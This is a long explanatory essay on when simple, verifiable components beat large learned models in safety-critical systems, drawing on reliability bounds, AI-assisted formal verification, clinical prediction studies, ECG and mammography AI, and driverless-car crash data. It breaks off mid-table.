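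Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands can fail together far more often than once in a million, the product of their failure rates, because some demands are harder than others. When the first channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too. If 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest, each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product.

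Littlewood and colleagues report that experiments have shown that two versions of a program cannot be assumed to fail independently, even when separate teams wrote them. A second version still helps, often a lot, but nobody can say how much it helps in a particular plant without measuring how strongly the two versions tend to fail on the same demands.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this for cases like Sizewell B, where one channel is very simple. They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B has a fault, so

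$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

We can multiply p_A by p_B because p_B is the probability that B's design contains any fault at all, and whether it does is the same for every demand. A failure of A suggests that the current demand is hard, but a hard demand cannot put a fault into a channel that has none. The calculation also uses the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so we do not need to know which demands would make B fail. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the probability that both channels fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

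In practice the assessors know neither number for certain, and their doubts about the two channels can be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the reactor, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term q for causes common to both channels:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le q + p_A \times p_B$$

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for q, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors put on such claims. The total for the example is then about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels until p_A and p_B are each 1 in 10,000 would cut their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Past a certain point, improving either channel barely lowers the total unless the shared sensors and requirements improve too.

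An incident in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a simple independent monitor. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers were supposed to move fuel between the tanks. The one rated healthier was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. The warning therefore depended on the same mistaken assessment of the computers' health as the fuel transfer did.

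The least certain number is p_B, the probability that channel B has a fault. Testers can estimate A's failure rate by counting its failures, but they can't estimate p_B that way because there is only one B, and it either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly, but they admit that nobody has experience of making such estimates. The second channel also has a drawback, because it can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. For a reactor that is usually an expensive nuisance, but an aircraft in flight has no equally safe state to switch to.

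Still, the result gives a precise reason to want one very simple component. The argument requires a channel that might plausibly have no faults at all, and a large learned system doesn't qualify. The complex channel could be a deep network if someone had properly measured its failure probability. The simple channel could even be learned if it were as small as the boiler's two-parameter logistic regression.

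### When proof becomes cheap

Until recently, hardly anyone could prove that a sizeable program was free of faults, because the work took too long. The standard example of success is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proof took 20 person-years, so each expert verified about 435 lines a year. At that rate, the primary system at Sizewell B would have taken some 230 person-years, so a designer who wanted proof had to keep the component small.

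Formal verification of software has quickly become more feasible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, its language model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner company, Theorem, started from fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds random data to a library and watches for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technical news report, explains that software converted these test programs into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, whereas ordinary fuzzing tests only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing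 had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text.

A few weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported similar work at Google DeepMind on the software library behind the Signal messaging app. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that the library's unmodified machine code has important security properties, such as keeping old messages secret if someone later steals a key.

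Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, because a proof checker can check them. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. This is much like Joe's sorting program, where a simple component catches the errors of a complex, unreliable one. In the Signal project, people still have to trust the checker and about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves.

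So Sha's third assumption is weaker than it was. Budgets are still finite, but far more can now be proved within them. For ordinary software, whether a program can be verified now depends less on whether it is simple. A designer who rejected a 20,000-line program in 2020 because nobody could verify it might need to reconsider, though the program would still be hard to understand and hard for its users to repair.

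The proofs, however, cover only part of what makes software safe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, on a model of one kind of processor and operating system. OpenNET adds that they exclude hardware faults and faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once. More importantly, a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. For example, a boiler alarm that never sounds would satisfy a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses this type of fault, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

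The difficulty has therefore moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this case on the blog of Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification and so has some commercial interest in the conclusion, but its examples are good. In one, researchers gave an AI system the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into formal mathematics (the right answer is 45). The system added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. In another study, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

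In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, easier proof can reduce p_B, the chance that the simple channel has a fault. It reduces q much less, which includes misunderstandings about what the plant needs. If proof cuts p_B a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and nothing else changes, the bound for the example system falls only by about half, from 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100,000. That is still a worthwhile improvement.

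### Using AI only at the design stage

When proofs take little work, engineers can also use AI to build a system that runs without any learned component. For the boiler, they might specify that the alarm must sound within one second whenever at least two of three pressure sensors read above 10 bar, and at no other time. A language model would then write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the engineers would install the program on a cheap chip.

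The installed alarm needs no internet connection and has no learned weights, and a supplier's model update cannot change its behaviour. Its code could be as short as what an engineer would write by hand. The model could also do more of the design work. It might search old boiler records for warning signs and suggest a rule, which the engineers could read and debate before proving anything about it.

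The plant might still need the model, or a specialist, when conditions change. If it replaces its sensors or thinning walls make 10 bar too high, someone has to change the specification and produce a new proof. Local staff who can read a three-line rule may not be able to repair a proof thousands of lines long.

The bigger restriction is that somebody must be able to write the specification. That is possible for the boiler because the inputs are measured quantities with an agreed meaning, and "above 10 bar" is already a formula. Nobody has a formula over pixels for "there is a pedestrian in this picture". This is largely why engineers train networks on examples of pedestrians, which people can recognise without a definition. If engineers could write a formula that covered people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by vans and people carrying umbrellas, they could use it as the detector and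 would not need to train a network.

An AI-written proof could show that the software running a pedestrian detector never crashes, but not that the detector recognises pedestrians, because the same proof would hold if the detector's weights were random. Engineers can also prove more limited properties of the network itself, for instance that slightly changing the brightness of a given picture will not change the answer. That is useful, but the unchanged answer may be wrong. Stronger proofs are possible where a network has only a few numerical inputs, as with some aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

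A designer can often split the job instead. Take an automatic brake. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay of τ before the brakes act and a deceleration of a, stops in a distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 15 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 22 metres. "Brake whenever the detector reports an obstacle closer than d plus a margin" is an exact specification, and an AI system could write a small program and prove that it meets the specification. The proved rule would still depend on a learned detector. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the car will not brake for that pedestrian, even though the proof is correct. The engineers must rely on testing for the detector, and a claim that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 46,000 encounters without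 a miss.

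## When does a small model predict as well as a large one?

An alarm that is easy to check has little advantage if a larger model would have caught many more emergencies. How much accuracy a designer loses by choosing a small model depends mostly on the data. With tables of measurements, where each row is a patient and each column a reading, the loss is often close to zero, but it is sometimes large enough to matter to patients.

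Most comparisons use the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts heart attacks, this is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have one than to a patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk will have a heart attack. Some models rank patients well but are badly calibrated.

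### Rudin's case against black boxes

The best-known argument for small models in serious decisions is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. On structured data with meaningful columns, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as deep networks.

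One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm found a list of three rules that is equally accurate and uses only age and the number of past crimes. The rules are also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73 percent with 130 entries (1 − 0.99^130) and about 2 percent with two.

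Rudin argues against the common proposal to keep a black box and add a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, she says, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. But engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find problems in records that went back to the nineteenth century. Correcting the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

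### Why noise leaves room for a simple model

The explanation for these results starts with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition. If F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss (the error score) of model f, and f* is the best model in the class, then the Rashomon set is

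$$R(F, f^*, \epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

In words, it contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best.

Suppose a nurse checks three signs: fast pulse, fast breathing and low blood pressure. A rule assigns "alarm" or "no alarm" to each of the eight combinations of signs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Assume that the combinations are equally common and that the best rule is to sound the alarm when at least two signs are present. Let ε be 5 percentage points of error.

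If the best rule is always right, a rule that gets one combination wrong has an error of 12.5 percent, and the Rashomon set contains only the best rule. If outcomes are noisy and the best rule is wrong for 40 percent of patients, getting one combination wrong adds only 2.5 points, because the opposite prediction is still correct for 40 percent of those patients. The set then contains every rule with at most two wrong combinations, or 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 rules. These include the three simplest useful rules, such as "alarm if the pulse is fast", which has an error of 45 percent.

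Those five points are not trivial, though. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the pulse rule loses half of the best rule's advantage over a coin toss. Choosing ε is a safety decision, and the amount of noise does not determine the right value.

Noise favors simple models more when data are scarce. Suppose the hospital has records of 80 patients, ten for each combination, and fits all eight answers by majority vote. With this much noise, each vote has about a 27 percent chance of being wrong, and the fitted rule has an average error of 45.3 percent. That is slightly worse than the pulse rule, which needs no fitting because doctors already know that a racing pulse is a bad sign. With 8,000 patients, the votes would almost always be right, and the fitted rule's error would be five percentage points lower than the pulse rule's.

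*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) sets out the general version of this argument. Noise makes it easier to overfit, or learn accidents of the training data. Analysts then see poor results on new data and restrict themselves to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds a geometric step. If the set of near-best models is big enough to contain every function close to a complicated one, it probably contains a smoother and simpler function too.

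The argument is weaker where there is no noise. In image recognition, for example, the photograph determines whether a chair is present, and complex networks dominate. But noise is only a rough guide. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions a low-noise collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well. The difficult case is a noise-free answer that depends on its inputs in a complicated way.

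A simple model can also use curves instead of straight lines. Rudin knows of no health or criminal justice model in which risk should rise in proportion to age, and recommends methods such as generalised additive models. These fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a person can still look at every curve.

Noise also depends on what someone has measured. In my nurse example, an outcome that looks random given pulse and breathing may become quite predictable once a blood test is added.

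### Aftershocks and the missing baseline

In 2018 DeVries and colleagues published a deep network that predicted where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. For each patch of ground, it took 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there. The network had six layers of 50 nodes and 13,451 parameters. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the classical stress measure, and *Nature*'s news pages reported that AI had solved the problem.

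Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the test with a two-parameter logistic regression that used a single, different measure of stress and also reached 0.85. They then replaced stress, which has to be estimated, with two quantities that seismologists can obtain soon after an earthquake: the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d, both in metres.

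$$P(\text{aftershocks}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10.18 - 2.32\log_{10} r + 1.16\log_{10} d)}}$$

This three-parameter model reached 0.86. For a slip of one metre, it gives 71 percent at 10 kilometres and 19 percent at 100.

The network had beaten a weak baseline. Mignan and Broccardo point out that the network's developers had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from simple stress measures in 2017. The case also shows that a good AUC does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Both the network and the regression learned from a sample balanced between patches with and without aftershocks, so the probabilities they predict are far too high in the field. Only 5.4 percent of the patches they gave more than a 50 percent chance of aftershocks actually had them.

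### Clinical prediction, then and now

Medicine has many more comparisons. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that applied both logistic regression and machine learning to the same clinical problem. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs. The reviewers checked 282 comparisons for five possible sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different inputs or testing them improperly.

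In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of its apparent advantage therefore seems to have come from unfair tests. However, the comparisons at low risk of bias do not rule out a difference of about 0.03 in either direction around an AUC of 0.75. The methods were also simple by today's standards, since 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer.

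Some later results look similar. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a clot removed. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine learning models had a mean AUC of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98).

The main newcomers are foundation models for tables. TabPFN, the first widely used one, is a large network trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a hospital's table as a prompt and predicts outcomes for new patients without further fitting. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 12 older methods on 12 tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less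 than 0.02. Comparing one model with the best of 12 somewhat favours the older methods.

This supports small models less than it seems to. The best performers were always boosted trees or random forests, never logistic regression. Those tree methods are old, inexpensive and quick to run, but they combine many decision trees, often hundreds, which is too many for a person to inspect.

Foundation models have also weakened the usual advice to use a small model when data are scarce. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, a study with few patients and ten inputs, TabPFN scored 0.822 and logistic regression 0.728. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the latest TabPFN scored 0.700 and logistic regression 0.673 when predicting loan defaults from 750 records, and the foundation models' lead over conventional methods shrank as the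 data grew. Foundation models probably do better with little data because they have already learned patterns common to many tables.

A model that ranks patients by risk more accurately does not necessarily estimate their risks more accurately. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events, using simulated patients because real patients' true risks cannot be known. TabPFN's calibration was equivalent to the regression's in 44 of 48 main scenarios and better in the other four, all of which had only 200 patients and a 3 percent event rate. In 12 of the scenarios, however, even a perfect model would have been rated only equivalent. At a 3 percent event rate, no method in the main comparison produced a well-calibrated model in more than half of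 the samples, even with 3,000 patients.

### Reading the whole patient record

A hospital record may contain thousands of dated diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and a large model can read them in order. The simple alternative is a table of how often each type of diagnosis or drug appears, which leaves out information such as the order of events.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, counted each of 388 categories separately for the past year and for all earlier years. Models using these counts had the best AUC on five of eight outcomes from a public set of Stanford records. A pair of language models, one summarising the record and the other predicting from the summary, had the best AUC on the other three. The summarisers had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest language models of 2026.

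*Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, run first on the same records and then on a British dataset of about 387,000 people.

| Method | Stanford, 15 tasks | UK Biobank, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| CLMBR, a network trained on 2.57 million Stanford records | 0.769 | 0.736 |
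| Language model that reads the record as text | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| CLMBR and the language model together | 0.788 | not reported |

The differences between the models were within the margin of error on the Stanford data, but the count-based model performed worst on the British data. CLMBR also had trouble there because it recognised only 16 percent of the medical codes, while the language model could read their descriptions. The language model also did much better than the count-based model when there were only a handful of training examples. However, it took nearly 22 hours to process the Stanford data, compared with six minutes for CLMBR.

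A small model's performance depends heavily on how its input counts are prepared. According to the Stanford leaderboard figures in *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), boosted trees on plain counts scored 0.774 for outcomes such as readmission, and CLMBR scored 0.824. When Hegselmann and colleagues added test values and timing to the counts, the trees also reached 0.824, so the gap had come from the inputs. On new diagnoses, plain logistic regression was already ahead of CLMBR, at 0.749 against 0.707, although some of those diseases were rare, with about 20 cases in the test set.

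Large models do predict better than small ones when trained on far more data. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, trained the Comet family of models on the records of 118 million patients. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* that on 78 tasks Comet, without any task-specific training, generally matched or beat models built for each task. It did worse than those models on the diagnoses tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers do not know why.

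The strongest evidence that large models can predict better than small ones comes from cancer. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a health-record model with 2.4 billion parameters predicted bladder cancer with an AUC of 0.911, against 0.819 for boosted trees. At a threshold that would give 1 percent of healthy people a false alarm, the large model flagged 30 percent of the people with cancer and the trees flagged 12.5 percent. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, a health-record model called MOTOR predicted cancer three years ahead better than boosted trees did one year ahead. When the researchers gave the trees more kinds of data, MOTOR still predicted better for many cancers, including lung, pancreatic and liver cancer.

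### Adding up a warning score

Hospital wards allow a direct comparison between learned models and a score that a nurse can work out on paper. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, uses breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. The nurse gives each reading no points if it is normal and more points the further it is from normal, then adds up the points. A patient with two points for fast breathing, two for a fast pulse, and one each for low oxygen, low blood pressure and fever scores 7. Hospitals commonly treat a score of 5 as moderate risk and 7 as high risk.

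Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, applied six scores to the same 362,926 stays in seven American hospitals. In 16,693 stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care. The table gives the results for five of the scores, with the alarm set at each score's high-risk level. The sixth, NEWS2, is a later version of NEWS and did about as well as the original.

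| Score | Type | AUC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 11 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 8 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 | 5 |

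NEWS, the paper score, beat two commercial products, but eCART clearly beat NEWS at all seven hospitals. It caught 1,473 more deteriorations with 4,809 fewer alarms. At the moderate level, eCART caught almost exactly as many deteriorations as NEWS while flagging 41,540 fewer stays, although NEWS gave a median of 31 hours' warning against eCART's 22. The research team had ties to AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so an independent replication would be useful. The study was also retrospective, and an extra alarm does not always save a patient.

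It is unclear how much of eCART's lead comes from its trees. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS does not use age, frailty or laboratory results. A logistic regression with more inputs might close part of the gap, and a hospital should try one before concluding that it needs a larger model.

### The Epic sepsis model was a simple one

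Hospital models that predict sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, have a poor reputation. Epic released one in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that independent tests of Epic's model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, the same family as the two-parameter boiler alarm. It was a black box in Rudin's terms only because it was proprietary, not because it was too complicated. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for its failure. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. Its developers had also judged it against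 labels that did not reflect the clinical definition of sepsis.

The second version of Epic's model uses boosted trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new model was better at every site and every alarm setting.

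Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local training at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the trees contributed. The new version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version.

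### Running the simple baseline first

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) remarks that very complex models are often among the first that practitioners try. Starting with simple ones takes little effort. A designer can begin with whatever score is already in use, then fit a penalised logistic regression, then an additive model with curves, and only then boosted trees and a foundation model. The designer should give them all the same inputs and test them on the same patients. The results also provide evidence about each condition that is supposed to favour a small model.

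Noise is likely if all the methods level off at about the same score. The designer can also look for patients with nearly identical readings but different outcomes. Neither check distinguishes true randomness from a missing measurement, so it is worth asking clinicians what they look at that isn't in the table.

One way to test whether only a few variables matter is to fit the small model with the best two inputs, then five, then ten, and see where the score stops rising. For aftershocks, it stopped rising after very few inputs. In Shaktah and colleagues' test on a heart disease called amyloidosis, even TabPFN relied mostly on a few of the inputs.

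A learning curve shows the effect of scarce data by comparing the models after each is trained on an eighth of the records, then a quarter, a half and all of them. If the large model's lead is still growing when all the records are used, more data would probably widen it. If a pretrained model leads mainly when there are few records, as in the credit study, the small model may catch up after another year or two of collecting them.

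Of the four cases, changing settings are the most doubtful. A small model is easier to repair when conditions change, but the evidence does not show that it withstands change better. The counts performed badly in Britain, the performance of Epic's regression varied wildly between hospitals, and Ebrahim found that no model was robust to a change in the event rate on real data. The way to test this is to hold back data from an entire hospital, or from the most recent year, and check both calibration and AUC on those data.

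Suppose that a model comes from a hospital where 10 percent of patients deteriorate and moves to one where 3 percent do. If nothing else differs, its odds need multiplying by

$$\frac{0.03/0.97}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.28$$

A predicted risk of 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25, then becomes about 6.5 percent. In practice more than the event rate will differ, so engineers fit a new two-parameter logistic regression that takes the old model's prediction as its input. Ebrahim found that doing this with 500 local patients largely repaired the damage for both large and small models. With only 100 patients it could make matters worse, and in one scenario it more than doubled TabPFN's average error.

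The final comparison should count patients at the alarm setting the hospital will use. Suppose the large model catches 30 emergencies that the small one misses, and the small one catches 20 that the large one misses. The difference is 10, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √50, or 7, so it is unclear which model is better. If the counts were 300 and 200, the difference of 100 would be more than four times what chance typically produces, and the hospital would need a very good reason to keep the small model.

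## Where do hand-written rules fail and learned systems do better?

The small models that did well on medical and earthquake data all started from tables of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's pulse or the distance from a rupture. A camera or a heart monitor instead produces thousands or millions of raw numbers. Hand-written rules mostly fail at the step where a designer has to find something worth measuring in those numbers, before setting any threshold.

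### From pixels to a pedestrian

A digital picture is a grid of brightness values. Suppose an engineer writes a rule to detect pedestrians, starting with "a dark upright shape, two to four times as tall as it is wide". A postbox fits this description, but a person bending down to tie a shoelace doesn't. The engineer adds a condition about legs, then another for long coats that hide the legs. Even "dark" is a problem, because every brightness value changes at dusk although the pedestrian hasn't changed.

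If pose, clothing, lighting and seven other factors each come in five varieties, there are 5^10 combinations, or nearly ten million. An engineer writing rules by hand can stop early and leave some combinations uncovered, or keep adding exceptions until the rules are no longer simple.

For years engineers chose by hand which measurements to take from a picture, such as the direction of the edges in each part, and fitted a fairly small model to the results. Deep networks learn the measurements as well. The National Academies report that this cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent in the 2010s. Because the older systems were already partly learned, the improvement came largely from learning the measurements too. An error rate of 3 percent would still be far too high for a car's brakes, and labelling photographs is a different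 task from noticing a person in the road.

Some things a driver has to recognise are even harder to put into rules. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Waymo uses a model that handles both images and language to interpret such scenes. Waymo also explains that the industry began with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, which became unmaintainable as they multiplied. Waymo is describing its own product, but the engineer had the same problem with the postbox.

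### Heart attacks that the standard rule misses

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles. The best-known sign of a blocked coronary artery is a raised ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after the main spike. A hand-written threshold rule seems ideal for detecting it. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, a review of 177 studies, lists the advantages of such rules: their logic is transparent and easy to audit and adjust.

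An artery can be blocked without raising the ST segment. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a 2026 review, between a quarter and a third of patients whose heart attacks do not meet the ST rule have a blocked artery. They often wait longer for treatment, and they are more likely to die than patients without a blockage. The trace often contains the information needed to detect the blockage, but not in the one feature the rule measures.

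The review describes a test by Al-Zaiti and colleagues, who trained machine-learning models on pre-hospital ECGs from 4,026 people with chest pain. Clinicians judged which patients had a blockage, and angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries, validated their judgements. The researchers then tried the model on 3,287 patients at two other sites.

| Reader of the ECG | AUC, original patients held back for testing | AUC, two other sites |
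|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Clinicians | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Commercial software | 0.78 | 0.75 |

At the new sites, if given one patient with a blockage and one without, the commercial software would rank the patient without a blockage as more likely to have one about a quarter of the time, and the model would do so about an eighth of the time. The software's AUC fell by 0.03 between the two tests and the model's by 0.04, so the software's performance did not hold up noticeably better in a new setting.

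A risk score based on the model detected 91 percent of blockages in the development data, and 99.3 percent of the patients it cleared had none. The second figure makes the score look safer than it is because blockages are uncommon among people with chest pain. A score can therefore miss one blockage in eleven and still be right about nearly everyone it clears.

*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* explains that the algorithms built into ECG machines are conventional "if-then" programs, and that emergency doctors are constantly interrupted to read new traces within ten minutes. Four recent publications had argued that doctors need not look at traces the software labels normal. Skipping those traces would save many interruptions, but it would put patients at risk whenever the software misses a blockage.

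The 2026 review describes Al-Zaiti's models only as machine learning, so their success is not evidence for deep networks specifically. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) compared a deep network for the same task, Queen of Hearts, with emergency physicians and two general-purpose language models. The study used only 36 ECGs, so one changed answer moves a physician's or model's accuracy by almost three percentage points.

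A more general problem is the standard researchers use to decide which answer is right. In 171 of the 177 studies in the earlier review, it was a cardiologist's reading of the same ECG, and only four used angiography. A network trained to agree with cardiologists can learn to miss the same blockages they miss.

### Breast screening with AI support

Older computer-aided mammography software marked suspicious spots using measurements that engineers had largely designed by hand. Many American clinics bought it in the 2000s, but it produced many false marks and did not clearly make screening more accurate.

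There is now much better evidence for the learned systems that replaced it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, in the trial's AI group a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them. The radiologists still made the decisions.

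The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Among about 106,000 women split equally between the groups, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to epocrates. Standard reading found 73.8 percent of the cancers, and AI-supported reading found a significantly higher share (p = 0.031).

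The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening does not lead to appreciably more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and it succeeded. This is useful because the AI group also needed less reading and radiologists are scarce. Some coverage went further, such as ecancer's claim that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12 percent. The rates do differ by 12 percent, but they correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √175, or 13, so a difference of 11 is weak evidence of any reduction.

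No trial of this kind has directly compared the old software with the new. The old software only marked spots, whereas the MASAI system also set how many radiologists would read each mammogram, so some of the improvement may come from using their time better.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published this independent comparison in July 2026.

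The hard part was deciding what counts as a crash. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people do not report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and excluded those that were not crashes or did not involve automated driving on a public road. They read the accounts of the rest to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and counted any they were unsure about.

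This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers compared these with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
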